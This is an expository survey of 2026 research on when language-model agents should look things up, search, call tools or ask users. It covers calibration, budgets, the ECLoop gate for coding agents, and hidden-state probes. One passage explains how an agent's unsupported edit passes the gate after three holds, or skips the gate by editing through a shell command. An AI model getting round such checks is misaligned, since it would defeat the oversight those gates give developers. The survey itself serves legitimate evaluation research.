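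These results depend on GPT-4o's marking. Three people checked its verdicts on 100 answers and accepted between 92% and 99.9% of them, but they rarely agreed on which verdicts were wrong, and Wu and colleagues call this only a limited check. The score also favours vague answers, because a paragraph of safe generalities can be entirely correct. Changing the search engine made little difference. With three alternatives to Google, GPT-OSS-120B scored between 0.75 and 0.78 under forced search and made about 150 searches when searching was optional.

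### Spending a limited number of calls

In another experiment, Wu and colleagues gave the models an imaginary $10,000 and varied the price of a search. At $50, for example, a model could afford 200 searches for the 500 names. One version of the prompt included the number of searches the model had left. Another included the budget, the price and the number of searches so far, so the model had to work out how many it had left. If a model overspent, the researchers counted only its earliest searches, up to the number it could afford.

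Most models searched less as the price rose, but not by enough to stay within budget. Qwen3-30B-A3B kept closest to its budget, followed by GPT-OSS-120B, while Gemma 3 and Qwen3-30B-IT often overspent even when a call cost more than $50. No model kept to its budget when the prompt didn't say how many calls were left. Mentioning the price slightly reduced what most models gained from searching, and reduced it much more for Mistral and Llama.

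The models also used their searches on the wrong questions. With a limit of 100 searches, Gemma 3 scored 0.63, up from 0.60 with none. Searching for 100 names at random would give about 0.64. Gemma 3 searches for 92% of the names it sees, so it uses up 100 searches on roughly the first 109, whatever they are. GPT-OSS-120B is more selective and scored 0.68 with 100 searches, compared with about 0.64 for random choice.

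Wu and colleagues compare this use of calls with the best possible selection, made with the results for all 500 names known. A model in the experiment sees the names one at a time and has to decide whether to save a call for a later one, so some of the gap between the two is unavoidable.

### The better of two runs

Wu and colleagues describe the hindsight best as an upper bound. Even without a budget, no real policy could be sure of reaching it, because it depends partly on luck. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of being right from memory and, independently, a 50% chance of being right after a search. At least one of the two answers will be right 75% of the time, but an agent that has to choose beforehand will be right only 50% of the time.

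In *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, Chen (2026) calculates this excess for systems that send each question to one of several models. For two options with chances of success p and q, where p is the larger and the runs are independent, the excess is (1 − p) × q, the chance that the better option fails and the other succeeds. With the port example's 95% and 80%, the excess is 0.05 × 0.8, or 4 percentage points. With 11 models, Chen estimated the excess at 0.4 points on school mathematics and 5.1 points on graduate-level science questions.

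A hindsight best is also unstable when there is only one answer for each option. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), the figure for one pair of models ranged from 95.2% to 98.0%, depending on which answer the researchers kept. One remedy is to choose the best option with half the answers and score it with the other half. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) did this for the related problem of how many answers to sample for each question, and the hindsight best fell by 2.2 points for one model and 2.6 for another.

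Some of the gap in the search experiment may be due to chance. Wu and colleagues ran the open models at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from their writing, but they had to run GPT-5.5 at temperature 1, and GPT-4o's marking can also vary. GPT-5.5's gains of 0.09 and losses of 0.08 are roughly what one would see if search made no difference and the scores fluctuated by chance. Running GPT-5.5 twice without search, and taking the better score each time, would show whether chance explains the result. Chance can't be the main explanation for GPT-OSS-120B, whose gains of about 0.20 are much larger than its losses of about 0.05.

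Luck also affects the 44% and the 32%. Some of the answers that scored above 0.9 without search did so by luck, and a second attempt without search would tend to score lower. Likewise, some of the low scores would have risen without search. Both percentages are therefore probably too high as estimates of the effect of search.

Even the part of the gap that isn't luck can be very hard to capture. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, tested systems that choose between eight small models after seeing only the question. Choosing the best model for each question in hindsight scored 10 to 31 points above the best single model, and the best system recovered between 7.5% and 14.4% of that difference. An agent deciding whether to search may do better, since it has some sense of its own confidence, but it would be unwise to expect it to close most of the gap.

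### What a model can do alone

Running a model more times without tools gives a better measure of how much it needs them. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) had models attempt 1,319 school word problems from GSM8K and 60 much harder problems from an American mathematics competition, 1,024 times each without tools. They then ran each problem eight times with an optional Python interpreter, and grouped the problems by how often the model had solved them without tools.

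Zeng and colleagues found no consistent relationship between how often a model solved a problem alone and how many tool calls it made. If models called tools when they needed them, they would make fewer calls on problems they could usually solve alone. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it solved alone more than 90% of the time. The exact figure is uncertain, because the paper elsewhere reports 0.56 calls per problem for Qwen3-8B on the easier school problems. Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often made no calls on problems they solved alone less than 20% of the time.

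The interpreter helped Qwen3-8B most on tasks where the model succeeded 20% to 40% of the time without it. On tasks where the model alone succeeded more than about 80% of the time, the interpreter made its results worse. Three weaker models did worse with the interpreter at every level of difficulty.

Zeng and colleagues attribute the missing calls to false confidence, where the model wrongly treats the problem as solved. They may be right, but another possible explanation is that some competition problems require an idea before there is anything to compute, and a model without the idea has little use for an interpreter. It would need help that the interpreter can't give, so skipping the call would not be a mistake. The evidence of unneeded calls is more convincing, because in those cases the model demonstrably didn't need the tool.

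The paper also has a simpler comparison, which covers more models but is easier to misread. It uses eight unaided attempts at each problem both to sort the problems into easy and hard and as the baseline. With the interpreter available, six leading models lost an average of 6.8 points on the easy problems and gained 29.6 on the hard ones. Part of each change is due to the luck described earlier, since the "easy" group includes problems on which a model happened to do well.

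Something besides the calls may also have lowered the scores. GLM-4.6, one of the six models, lost 5 points on the easy problems while making only 0.09 calls per problem. The calls alone would explain that loss only if more than half of them had turned a right answer into a wrong one.

Merely offering a model a tool can change its answers. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 500 easy questions, first without a tool and then with one on a related subject that couldn't answer them. The share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool only 7.8% of the time. It correctly identified an anemometer without a tool, but with a weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather information. Two of the six models barely changed. Adding one sentence of instructions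 recovered most of the lost correct answers.

This complicates the three-run design, because a model that is free to choose differs from a model without tools in both its ability to make calls and its prompt, which mentions a tool. Wu and colleagues largely avoid the problem by first having the model decide whether to search. If it decides not to, it then gets the original question with no mention of the tool.

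An earlier measure, the overuse rate, counts only unneeded calls, so a model could get a perfect score by never using a tool. *SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the share of all questions that a model can answer alone but uses a tool for anyway. On the GSM8K problems, the rate for Llama 3.1 8B was above 50%. Qian and colleagues also gave 50 questions that needed no tools to two agent systems built on GPT models. XAgent made 44 calls and AgentGPT made 16, and both were about ten times slower than GPT alone. However, 35 of XAgent's calls were to the file system, and in the example the paper discusses, XAgent was saving results redundantly, not looking anything up.

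### How one model can make both errors

The same model can overuse tools on one task and underuse them on another. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, ran each question ten times without a tool and counted the tool as needed if the model failed even once. On 4,000 arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B made an unneeded call 38.2% of the time and missed a needed one 3.5% of the time. On 817 factual questions, it made an unneeded search 13.2% of the time and missed a needed one 17.9% of the time. The smaller Qwen3-4B showed the opposite pattern, missing needed calls more often than it made unneeded ones on arithmetic and doing the reverse on factual questions.

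Under this strict criterion, a model that is right nine times out of ten counts as needing help, which inflates the number of missed calls. The criterion also measures need rather than utility, so some of the "missed" searches might have found nothing useful. But neither point explains why the balance of errors reversed between the two tasks.

A model will both miss needed tool calls and make unneeded ones whenever its decision to call a tool has little to do with need. Suppose a model needs help with 40 of 100 questions and calls the tool half the time, whether or not it needs help. It will miss 20 needed calls and make 30 unneeded ones. If a developer raises the rate to 80%, the model will miss only 8 needed calls but make 48 unneeded ones. To reduce both errors, the model has to get better at telling which questions it would get wrong without the tool.

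Models may be responding to how a question looks. A sum looks like a job for a calculator whether it is hard or easy. A question about a popular misconception, like those in the factual set, can look easy because the wrong answer is familiar. The port question is similar.

### Why more evidence can make answers worse

According to Good's theorem, an ideal reasoner can't expect to do worse by making a free observation. Individual answers can still get worse. If a reliable reference book has a misprint, for example, even an ideal reader will sometimes copy it. The 48 answers that got worse in the search experiment are therefore not puzzling by themselves, but it is puzzling that forced lookups sometimes lowered the average, as they did for GPT-5.5 on the short factual questions and for six of seven models on the word problems.

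Language models often fail to ignore search results that don't help. In an example from Wu and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B describes "Sky Blue". Without search, it wrote about the colour and every claim was correct. The search results were mostly about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues. Given those results, the model wrote about football, which it knew less well, and scored 0.58. It also added details that weren't in the snippets, such as the opponent in a 3–0 win.

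Instructions can also prevent a model from ignoring what it finds. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that was told to answer only from the passages it was given. When the passages were true but off the subject, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. With neither passages nor that instruction, it was right 83.7% of the time. Even with properly retrieved passages, it was about six points less accurate than with none, because retrieval sometimes missed the answer. Developers usually write such an instruction to stop the model from making things up, but it also prevents the model from using what it learned in training.

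Search results may also reduce how much a model reasons. *IRB* (2026) found that every reasoning model it tested wrote fewer reasoning tokens when retrieved text was available. The text also seemed to make models more likely to answer questions that contained a false premise, even when they could identify the false premise from memory.

In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of harm more widely, using questions with no proper answer, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the American state. Search raised the average accuracy of nine models on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On unanswerable ones, the models correctly abstained less often with search, but much of the drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate fell from 61% to 28%. The other eight fell by about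 2.5 points on average. Search therefore seems to discourage abstention, though only slightly for most models.

The calculator never returns a wrong result, so the errors must come from how the model uses it. On the multiplication task, forcing Llama 3.2 to use the calculator turned 166 of its right answers into wrong ones and corrected none. A model can write the wrong expression or fail to carry the result into its answer. In the basic rule, p_look therefore depends on both the model and the tool, and a developer can't assume that it is high because the tool is accurate.

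### Where the tasks differ from an agent's work

Nearly all of these tasks involve arithmetic or public facts. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their findings from mathematics with a Python interpreter may not apply to search engines and other tools. None of these experiments covers environment state, such as the port in a particular project's configuration file, and the comparison method itself has problems there.

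Suppose a researcher asks a model 1,024 times which port a service uses, without letting it open the file. It will probably answer "8080" nearly every time. If the project does use 8080, those answers will look like knowledge, and any lookup will count as unneeded. If somebody has changed the port to 9090, nearly every answer will be wrong, and skipping the lookup will count as an error. But the model had the same information in both cases, so the right decision was the same. To measure how much this kind of fact needs a lookup, researchers would have to average over many projects that look alike to the model before it opens the file.

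The scores also weight every error equally, and because each question is independent, they don't measure the benefit of a lookup that supports several later claims.

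## Experiments that change the price of looking or require it

Researchers have tried two ways to get an agent to look things up at the right times. One is to tell the agent what a lookup costs and let it decide whether to look. The other is to prevent it from acting until it has looked. Some of the tasks depend on files that the model has never seen, so these experiments also cover environment state, which the comparisons of answers with and without a tool left out.

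### Opening boxes at a price

*Calibrate-Then-Act* tests what happens when the agent knows the relevant probabilities and how much each lookup reduces the reward. Ding and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, three tasks with the discounted reward, in which each lookup multiplies the value of a right answer by a number below 1.

In the box puzzle, the simplest task, one of three boxes holds a prize, and the model can either check a box or name one and end the game. Over 100 games, the researchers varied the discount and the chance that each box held the prize, and compared the model's moves with the best possible policy. In some runs they switched off the reasoning that the model writes before it acts.

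| Version of the model | Games matching the best policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No probabilities, no reasoning | 11% | 0.441 |
| No probabilities, with reasoning | 23% | 0.476 |
| Probabilities, no reasoning | 20% | 0.436 |
| Probabilities, with reasoning | 94% | 0.625 |
| Best policy | 100% | 0.649 |

The rise from 23% to 94% is less impressive than it looks, because the best policy depends on the probabilities and a model without them can match it only by luck. At these discounts, a player who knows only that one box holds a prize can earn at most about 0.50 on average. The model earned 0.476, so it was playing quite well with what it knew.

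The comparison between 20% and 94% is more informative, because both versions had the same probabilities. In one game the chances were 4%, 68% and 28%, and each check cut the reward to a fifth. Naming the 68% box at once is worth 0.68, while checking it first is worth only 0.19. With reasoning, the model worked this out and named the box. Without reasoning, it checked the 4% box, then the 68% box, found both empty and named the last one, for a reward of 0.04. (Naming the 68% box would have earned nothing in that game, but it was still the better choice.)

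### Questions with a varying price for retrieval

Outside a puzzle, the probabilities have to be estimated. Ding and colleagues next used 1,000 questions from PopQA, the set of questions on famous and obscure subjects. The model could retrieve text once before answering. For each question they drew a discount factor between 0.1 and 0.65, and a right answer after retrieval earned that fraction of what a right answer from memory earned.

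The prompt always included the discount and how often the model is right after retrieval. In the Calibrate-Then-Act version, it also included an estimate of the model's chance of answering that question correctly from memory.

| Method | Retrieved | Right answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always retrieve | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Model without reasoning | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
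| Model with reasoning | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Model with reasoning and the estimate | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

Without reasoning, the model retrieved almost every time, whatever the price. With reasoning, it retrieved less, but the price still had little effect. It tended to answer if it could produce a plausible answer and to retrieve otherwise. Sometimes its reasoning mentioned the price, but its choice did not take the price into account. Once it had the estimate, it retrieved much more often when the price was low than when it was high, and its choices matched the best policy more often than they did without the estimate.

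The gain in reward was only 0.010 over 1,000 questions, which could easily be chance. A rule that ignored the question and retrieved whenever the discount was above 0.39 would have earned about 0.26, and the reasoning model already earned more than that without the estimate. The experiment is better evidence that the estimate affects when the model retrieves than that this effect increases reward.

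The same small model also spent selectively in an experiment that gave it no probabilities. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Knowledge Is Not Free*, priced each passage at 0, 1 or 4 according to how hard its source is to access. Wikipedia was free, and paywalled journals cost 4. The agent bought passages one at a time from a budget of 20 per question. On general questions it spent 0.50 on average and still scored higher than every fixed rule for choosing passages. On medical exam questions, for which the expensive group included medical textbooks, it spent 5.08. The agent seems to have spent more where the passages it bought were more useful. But each source's price stayed the same throughout, so the experiment can't show whether the agent would buy less from a source if its price rose.

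### Correcting the model's stated confidence

Ding and colleagues estimated the model's chance of being right from memory by asking it how confident it was and then correcting the number. Expected calibration error is the usual measure of how much correction a model needs. To calculate it, researchers group answers with similar stated confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps. For Qwen3-8B the error was 0.618, or about 62 percentage points. The model was right about 23% of the time from memory, so its typical stated confidence was probably around 84%.

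The correction, called isotonic regression, uses a separate set of questions with known answers. It replaces each stated confidence with roughly the share of answers that were right at that level, while ensuring that a higher stated confidence never gets a lower corrected value. If 30% of the answers given with 90% confidence were right, 90% becomes about 30%. This correction cut the calibration error to 0.029.

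The correction matters here because the model has to compare its estimate with the discounted value of retrieving. Even at the smallest discount, retrieving is worth only 0.65 × 0.58, or about 0.38, so a model that used its own uncorrected estimate of 84% would not retrieve at any discount in the experiment. The corrected estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, so the discount can change the decision.

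Correcting confidence scores doesn't always improve the decisions based on them. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that watch an agent and step in when it seems likely to fail. Correction cut the calibration error of a confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006, but the decisions got no better. The system found its cut-off by trying different values, so rescaling the score only moves the best cut-off to a new number. Correction is useful when the cut-off is calculated from real costs, as in Ding and colleagues' rule.

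Rescaling also cannot separate two cases that have the same score. Among the cases where Zhang and colleagues predicted failure with a score above 0.7, bringing in an expert was the best action in 46% and giving up was best in 48%, and the two kinds of case were mixed all along the scale. Similarly, the prompt in the retrieval experiment gave every question the same chance of success after retrieval, so two questions that the model was equally unlikely to know got the same treatment, even if the search tool could find only one of the answers.

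### A file format that the model has to guess

The file-reading task is closer to the port question. The model gets the name of a CSV file (a table stored as plain text) and a question about its contents, such as which user has the highest score. To read the table, the model's code must specify the right column separator, quotation mark and number of header rows to skip. A wrong setting causes an error or scrambles the columns.

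A filename gives clues to a file's format. If a file is called `must_eu.csv`, there is about an 85% chance that its separator is a semicolon, a 59% chance that it uses double quotation marks and a 61% chance that no row needs skipping. Ding and colleagues generated 2,000 files at random from probabilities like these, so even the best guesses from the filenames would sometimes be wrong.

Before answering, the model can test a setting, which reveals its true value, or run code based on a guess and see the result. Both reduce the reward. The researchers varied the reduction for a run from the equivalent of half a test to that of four tests, and this determines whether it is better to run or test first. The best guess for `must_eu.csv` has a 30% chance of being right on all three settings. Suppose a test multiplies the reward by 0.77, as in one of the paper's examples, and a failed run reveals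 nothing. If a run is equivalent to half a test, running the guess first and testing only after a failure earns 0.51 on average, against 0.40 for testing all three settings first. If a run is equivalent to four tests, running first earns 0.15 and testing first earns 0.16.

| Version of the model | Tests per task | Runs per task | Right answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.67 | 1.42 | 95.8% | 0.229 |
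| Untrained, with probabilities | 2.51 | 1.41 | 94.5% | 0.240 |
| Trained | 2.13 | 1.39 | 99.7% | 0.259 |
| Trained, with probabilities | 1.98 | 1.46 | 99.1% | 0.268 |

Before training, when it wasn't given the probabilities, the model always tested at least one setting before running any code. Reinforcement learning on 1,400 of the files, at all four penalty ratios, raised its reward, but on the test files the trained model still never ran code first, even when running code carried the smaller penalty. It had seen many filenames with their formats, so it could in principle have learned what the names indicated about format.

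For the other versions, Ding and colleagues trained a tiny separate network to estimate the settings from the filename and put its probabilities in the prompt. The model then varied the order of its actions with the penalty for checking, even before reinforcement learning. That may explain why training worked better with the probabilities. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen choices the model sometimes makes, so it can't teach a model to run code first if the model never does so.

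The gain from 0.259 to 0.268 is only 3.5%, and the share of right answers fell slightly. Nearly all of the gain came from tasks where a run cost no more than a test. The gain was 0.022 when a run cost half as much as a test and 0.012 when the two cost the same. At the two settings where a run cost more than a test, there was no significant difference, which makes sense because testing first is then close to the best policy.

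A fixed rule could do nearly as well in each case. At the three lower prices, the trained model with probabilities did not significantly beat a rule of running the best guess from the filename first. At the highest price, it did no better than a rule of always testing first. A developer who knows the price can therefore pick the better rule. The flexible agent is more useful when the price changes from job to job, such as when tests take two seconds in one project and forty minutes in another.

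The probabilities also have to be fairly good. With noisy or uniform probabilities, the trained model's reward fell to 0.251, slightly below that of the model trained without probabilities. With confidently wrong ones, it fell to 0.203, below that of the untrained model.

### Holding an edit until the agent has looked

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer*, took part of the decision about when to check away from the agent. Their system, ECLoop, sits between a coding agent and the project's files and holds back an edit until the agent has inspected what the edit depends on.

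When a task begins, a language model reads the bug report and an outline of the project, then lists what the agent should observe before it edits code or submits a fix. Many items describe a role, such as the callers of the function to be edited (the other parts of the program that use it). ECLoop then uses ordinary program analysis to identify the functions and files that fill these roles. It can identify callers only after the agent proposes an edit, because the proposal shows which function is involved. It drops any item that it can't match to something specific in the project.

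As the agent works, ECLoop reads each command and its output, and records which files and lines the agent viewed, what it searched for, and which tests it ran, with their results. Fixed rules, not a language model, compare this record with the list, so the agent can't satisfy an item by claiming to have looked.

The agent sees the remaining items at every step and can read, search and run diagnostics freely. When the agent proposes an edit or a final submission, ECLoop checks the items that apply to that action. If any are unmet, ECLoop holds the action and reports what is missing. After three holds on the same target, it lets the action through but records the unmet items.

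In the port example, the list might require the agent to open the configuration file before writing a port number into another program's settings. If the agent tried to write 8080 from memory, ECLoop would hold the edit and report which file the agent hadn't read, no matter how sure the agent was.

Xu and colleagues tested ECLoop on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and requests from public software projects, with hidden tests that determine whether a fix works. They ran two models, GPT-5-mini and MiniMax-M2.5, in each of two agent programs, the minimal research tool mini-swe-agent and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Each version of the agent attempted each task once. "Newly solved" and "newly failed" compare the two attempts.

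| Agent program and model | Solved without ECLoop | Solved with ECLoop | Newly solved | Newly failed | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent, GPT-5-mini | 56.2% | 68.0% | 68 | 9 | −12.1% |
| mini-swe-agent, MiniMax-M2.5 | 75.8% | 80.6% | 33 | 9 | −6.2% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5-mini | 40.4% | 50.8% | 68 | 16 | −5.4% |
| Codex CLI, MiniMax-M2.5 | 74.8% | 79.8% | 35 | 10 | −1.4% |

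The four gains range from 4.8 to 11.8 percentage points, all far too large to be due to chance. Some individual tasks would have switched between solved and unsolved anyway, because two runs of the same agent seldom solve exactly the same tasks. The weaker model gained about twice as many points as the stronger one, so today's best models, which leave fewer tasks unsolved, would probably gain less.

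ECLoop both gives the agent a checklist and holds its edits, and the checklist alone might explain the improvement. To test this, Xu and colleagues removed one part at a time on a sample of 100 tasks. GPT-5-mini solved 68 tasks with the full system, 58 when it could see the checklist but ECLoop did not hold edits, and 63 when ECLoop held edits but did not show the checklist in advance. Both parts seem to help, and holding edits seems to help more, although a difference of five tasks out of 100 could be luck.

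More thinking did not have the same effect. In a separate comparison, the model reviewed and revised its own finished fix up to three times, and the share of solved tasks fell by 1.4 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.8 for MiniMax-M2.5. A review can catch a slip in reasoning, but it won't reveal that the fix conflicts with a file the agent never opened.

### Why more looking can cost less

Extra reading can reduce the total number of tokens an agent uses by preventing wrong edits, which create a lot of work. After a wrong edit, the agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the cause in the wrong place and rewrites what it wrote. All of this adds to the text that the model processes on every later turn.

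With GPT-5-mini in mini-swe-agent, average use fell from 179,000 tokens per task to 157,000, including the tokens spent writing the list. The 22,000 tokens saved are about what a coding agent typically needed to recover from one false assumption in the runs that Shan and colleagues studied. The total cost of the 500 tasks fell from $23.60 to $21.18. The agent also solved more of them, so the cost per solved task fell proportionally more, from 8.4 cents to 6.2.

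In the basic rule, c should be the work a lookup takes minus any later work it saves. In these four set-ups, c was below zero on average, so the lookups would have been worth making even if they hadn't improved the fixes.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the savings are greatest where the agent would otherwise fail often, but their figures support this only weakly. GPT-5-mini in Codex CLI failed most often, on almost 60% of the tasks, and saved 5.4%. The averages may also hide tasks on which ECLoop made the agent read things it didn't need. The result depends on reading taking little effort compared with a failed repair, so it wouldn't carry over to a lookup that takes forty minutes or interrupts a colleague.

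### What the gate cannot guarantee

ECLoop can establish that the agent viewed certain lines, but the agent may still misunderstand them. For example, the agent may open the right configuration file but take the port from a section that applies only to testing.

The list can also be incomplete because the model that drives the agent also writes the list, and may omit from it anything it overlooks when acting. The problem of unimagined possibilities recurs here, but it is milder because program analysis finds callers that the model has not encountered. A vague bug report also produces a poor list, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the reports in SWE-bench Verified are clearer than many real ones.

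Because ECLoop allows only three holds, an agent that keeps proposing the same unsupported edit eventually gets it through. Xu and colleagues attribute most of the newly failed tasks in mini-swe-agent to wrong edits that ECLoop let through this way. Without a limit, though, one impossible item could block a task forever.

A gate works only on the actions it intercepts. Varun (2026) points out in *Before the First Edit?* that a rule triggered by calls to an editing tool can miss an agent that changes the same file with a shell command. A plain answer to the user may not trigger the rule either. ECLoop checks edits and submissions, so an agent that only told the developer "8080" would not trigger it.

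### Asking as a way of looking

Asking the user is also a way to look something up, and it takes the user's time and patience. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built an agent much like the one Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested on household planning. The agent asks a question only if it expects the answer to improve its decision by more than a fixed penalty per question. Dong and colleagues tested it on guessing an animal, diagnosing an illness, choosing a flight and shopping online.

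The experiment compared the agent with simpler policies, such as asking a fixed number of questions or asking until the model was confident enough, each tuned for the task and the price per question. The agent needed no tuning and did at least as well as the best of them in 18 of 20 conditions. It also took account of the stakes. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correctly identified animal, and at the same price per question, the agent kept asking about the illness for several rounds after a confidence rule would have stopped.

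The agent did worse when the penalty for asking a question was higher. In the combined animal and diagnosis game with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it beat the best tuned policy by 1.36 points when each question carried a penalty of 0.05, but lost by 0.90 when the penalty was 0.10. At 0.20, the best policy was to ask nothing, which scored 0, and the agent scored −0.96 because it still asked. A rough estimate of a question's value is good enough when the penalty is low, but near the point where asking stops being worthwhile, a small overestimate leads to a wrong decision. The fixed penalty is also a simplification, since most people would find a tenth question more annoying than the first.

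*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) compared models with 42 people in a version of the game Battleship. A player who can't see the ships may ask a partner up to 15 yes-or-no questions and fire up to 40 shots. The people and GPT-5, the strongest model in this part of the study, asked about eight questions per game and saved some for later in the game. Llama-4-Scout and GPT-4o asked 14 or 15, and Llama-4-Scout asked most of them before firing many shots. 18.5% of Llama-4-Scout's questions and 14.6% of GPT-4o's could not have given the player any new information.

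The researchers then added a program that keeps a large sample of the ship layouts consistent with the answers so far. It picks the most informative question and the most likely target, and asks the question only if the answer should improve the next shot by enough to justify the delay. With this help, Llama-4-Scout's win rate against the human players rose from 8% to 82%. Better questions alone hardly improved the weaker models' aim, because those models didn't use the answers well. Most of the improvement came only when the program also chose the shots. This approach is easier to use in Battleship, where a program can generate possible boards, than in most of an agent's work, because a program has no list of all the ways a software project might be set up.

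### Choosing between a price and a gate

Supplying probabilities and requiring lookups address different weaknesses. Qwen3-8B could weigh the price of looking against a probability, but it estimated the probability poorly. When it was given a better estimate, its choices followed the price. The developer has to produce that estimate from questions with known answers or from many similar files. In the port example, a developer with records from a few hundred projects could estimate how often an untouched template actually uses 8080. Without such records, the agent has only its own confidence, which was off by 62 points in the retrieval experiment.

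A gate like ECLoop's doesn't depend on that confidence, so it stops an agent that is wrongly certain as well as one that is unsure. But like any fixed rule, it will sometimes require the agent to read a file it could have described correctly without looking. The gains, 3.5% in reward and up to 11.8 points in solved tasks, don't show which approach is better, because the tasks and measures differ.

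*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines these approaches. It describes an agent that stored a customer's address sixty days ago. If the agent is about to send printed documents there, checking the address is more trouble than the occasional mistake. If it is about to send something valuable, it should confirm the address first, even though the stored address is just as reliable as before. The paper's gate therefore works out which remembered facts an action depends on, estimates the chance that each is wrong from its age, source and other signs, and checks a fact only if the result could change the decision and is worth the trouble.

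The gate was tested on 640 simulated tasks in which some of the agent's stored facts had gone out of date. On the paper's measure of harmful approvals, an agent that never checked scored 66.7% and one that checked everything it could scored 23.7%. An agent using the gate scored 0%, spent about 40% less on checks than the agent that checked everything it could, and still approved every safe action.

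Wang and colleagues also adapted Calibrate-Then-Act to these tasks. Their adaptation made very few checks and scored 63.6%, hardly better than never checking. It may not represent the original fairly, but the result is unsurprising, because the discounted reward doesn't depend on how much harm an error does. In a second environment, a simplified version of the gate spent 21% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information, but it blocked a few safe actions and completed slightly fewer tasks.

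## What a model's internal states reveal about its need to look

An agent deciding whether to look something up has to judge how far to trust its memory. Its stated confidence can be badly wrong, as Qwen3-8B's was in the retrieval experiment, so some researchers have tried to estimate the need for a lookup from the model's internal activity instead.

As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. For Qwen3-4B, the last token of the prompt has 37 hidden states of 2,560 numbers each, or 94,720 numbers in all, and they exist before the model starts its reply. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability, such as the probability that the model will fail without a tool. Researchers find the weights by training the probe on questions whose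 outcomes they already know.

The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen question that needs a tool above a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

### The When2Tool benchmark

Sun and colleagues built When2Tool, a set of 18 simulated environments, to test whether models call tools when they need them. The environments cover three reasons a model may need a tool: a calculation may be too large to do reliably, the model may never have learned a fact, or a procedure may have too many steps to follow without a mistake. Each reason has five environments with self-contained tasks and one whose tasks chain three steps together.

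Every environment has easy, medium and hard tasks. An easy history task is to say when people first landed on the Moon, a medium one is to give the year of the Treaty of Tordesillas, and a hard one is to answer a question about the "Accord of Velmorath", an invented treaty that exists only in the benchmark's database. Without tools, six models solved an average of 69.4% of the easy tasks, 54.4% of the medium ones and 15.5% of the hard ones. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, solved only 37% of the easy tasks, so many of the 864 calls it made on them were probably needed.

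Sun and colleagues first tried to reduce calls by changing the prompt. Telling models to use tools "only if necessary" made little difference. Telling them that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly cut Qwen3-4B's calls from 2,118 to 484 over 2,250 tasks, but its accuracy fell by 18.5 points. Every 100 calls saved on easy tasks led to about 17 more wrong answers, and every 100 saved on hard tasks led to about 42 more.

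Across the six models, the prompt removed about 0.55 calls per easy task and 0.35 per hard task, so it cut many of the calls that the models needed most. These counts are better evidence of poor choice than the performance lost per skipped call. That loss would be larger on hard tasks even if the models chose well, because tools help more there.

Asking models to reason about their need for a tool before acting broke tool calling in the two Llama models. They wrote that they would use a tool but almost never produced a valid call. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 83.1% to 47.9% for Llama 3.3 70B. Because the models failed at writing the call, these drops are weak evidence of how well they judged their need. Reasoning first helped some of the Qwen models. When told to use tools sparingly, Qwen3-14B scored 77.3% with 1,020 calls without reasoning first, and 85.5%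 with about the same number when it did.

### From a probe to a first sentence

Sun and colleagues ran each model on the tasks without tools and labelled a task as needing a tool if the model got it wrong. They trained a probe for each model on 900 tasks and tested it on 2,250 others. AUROC ranged from 0.89 for Qwen3-1.7B to 0.96 for Qwen3-14B, and was still at least 0.81 with only 90 training tasks. The probes for the Llama models scored above 0.9, although those models could hardly call a tool after reasoning. Sun and colleagues conclude that models "already know" when they need tools but fail to act on it.

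Their method for using this signal, Probe&Prefill, has three steps:

1. The model processes the prompt, as it has to do anyway, and the program around it copies the hidden states of the last token.
2. The probe converts these into a probability that the model needs a tool, and the program compares the result with a threshold set by the developer.
3. The program writes the first sentence of the model's reply. Below the threshold, this is "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it is "I need to use a tool for this question."

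The model continues from that sentence and can still go against it. The probe adds less than a millisecond. A higher threshold avoids more calls but misses more of the needed ones. With the threshold at 0.5, the results on the 2,250 tasks were as follows.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy with the probe | Calls before | Calls with the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.2% | 88.3% | 2,709 | 2,128 |
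| Qwen3-4B | 89.2% | 88.5% | 2,118 | 1,309 |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.7% | 92.4% | 2,211 | 1,227 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.1% | 90.1% | 2,404 | 1,155 |
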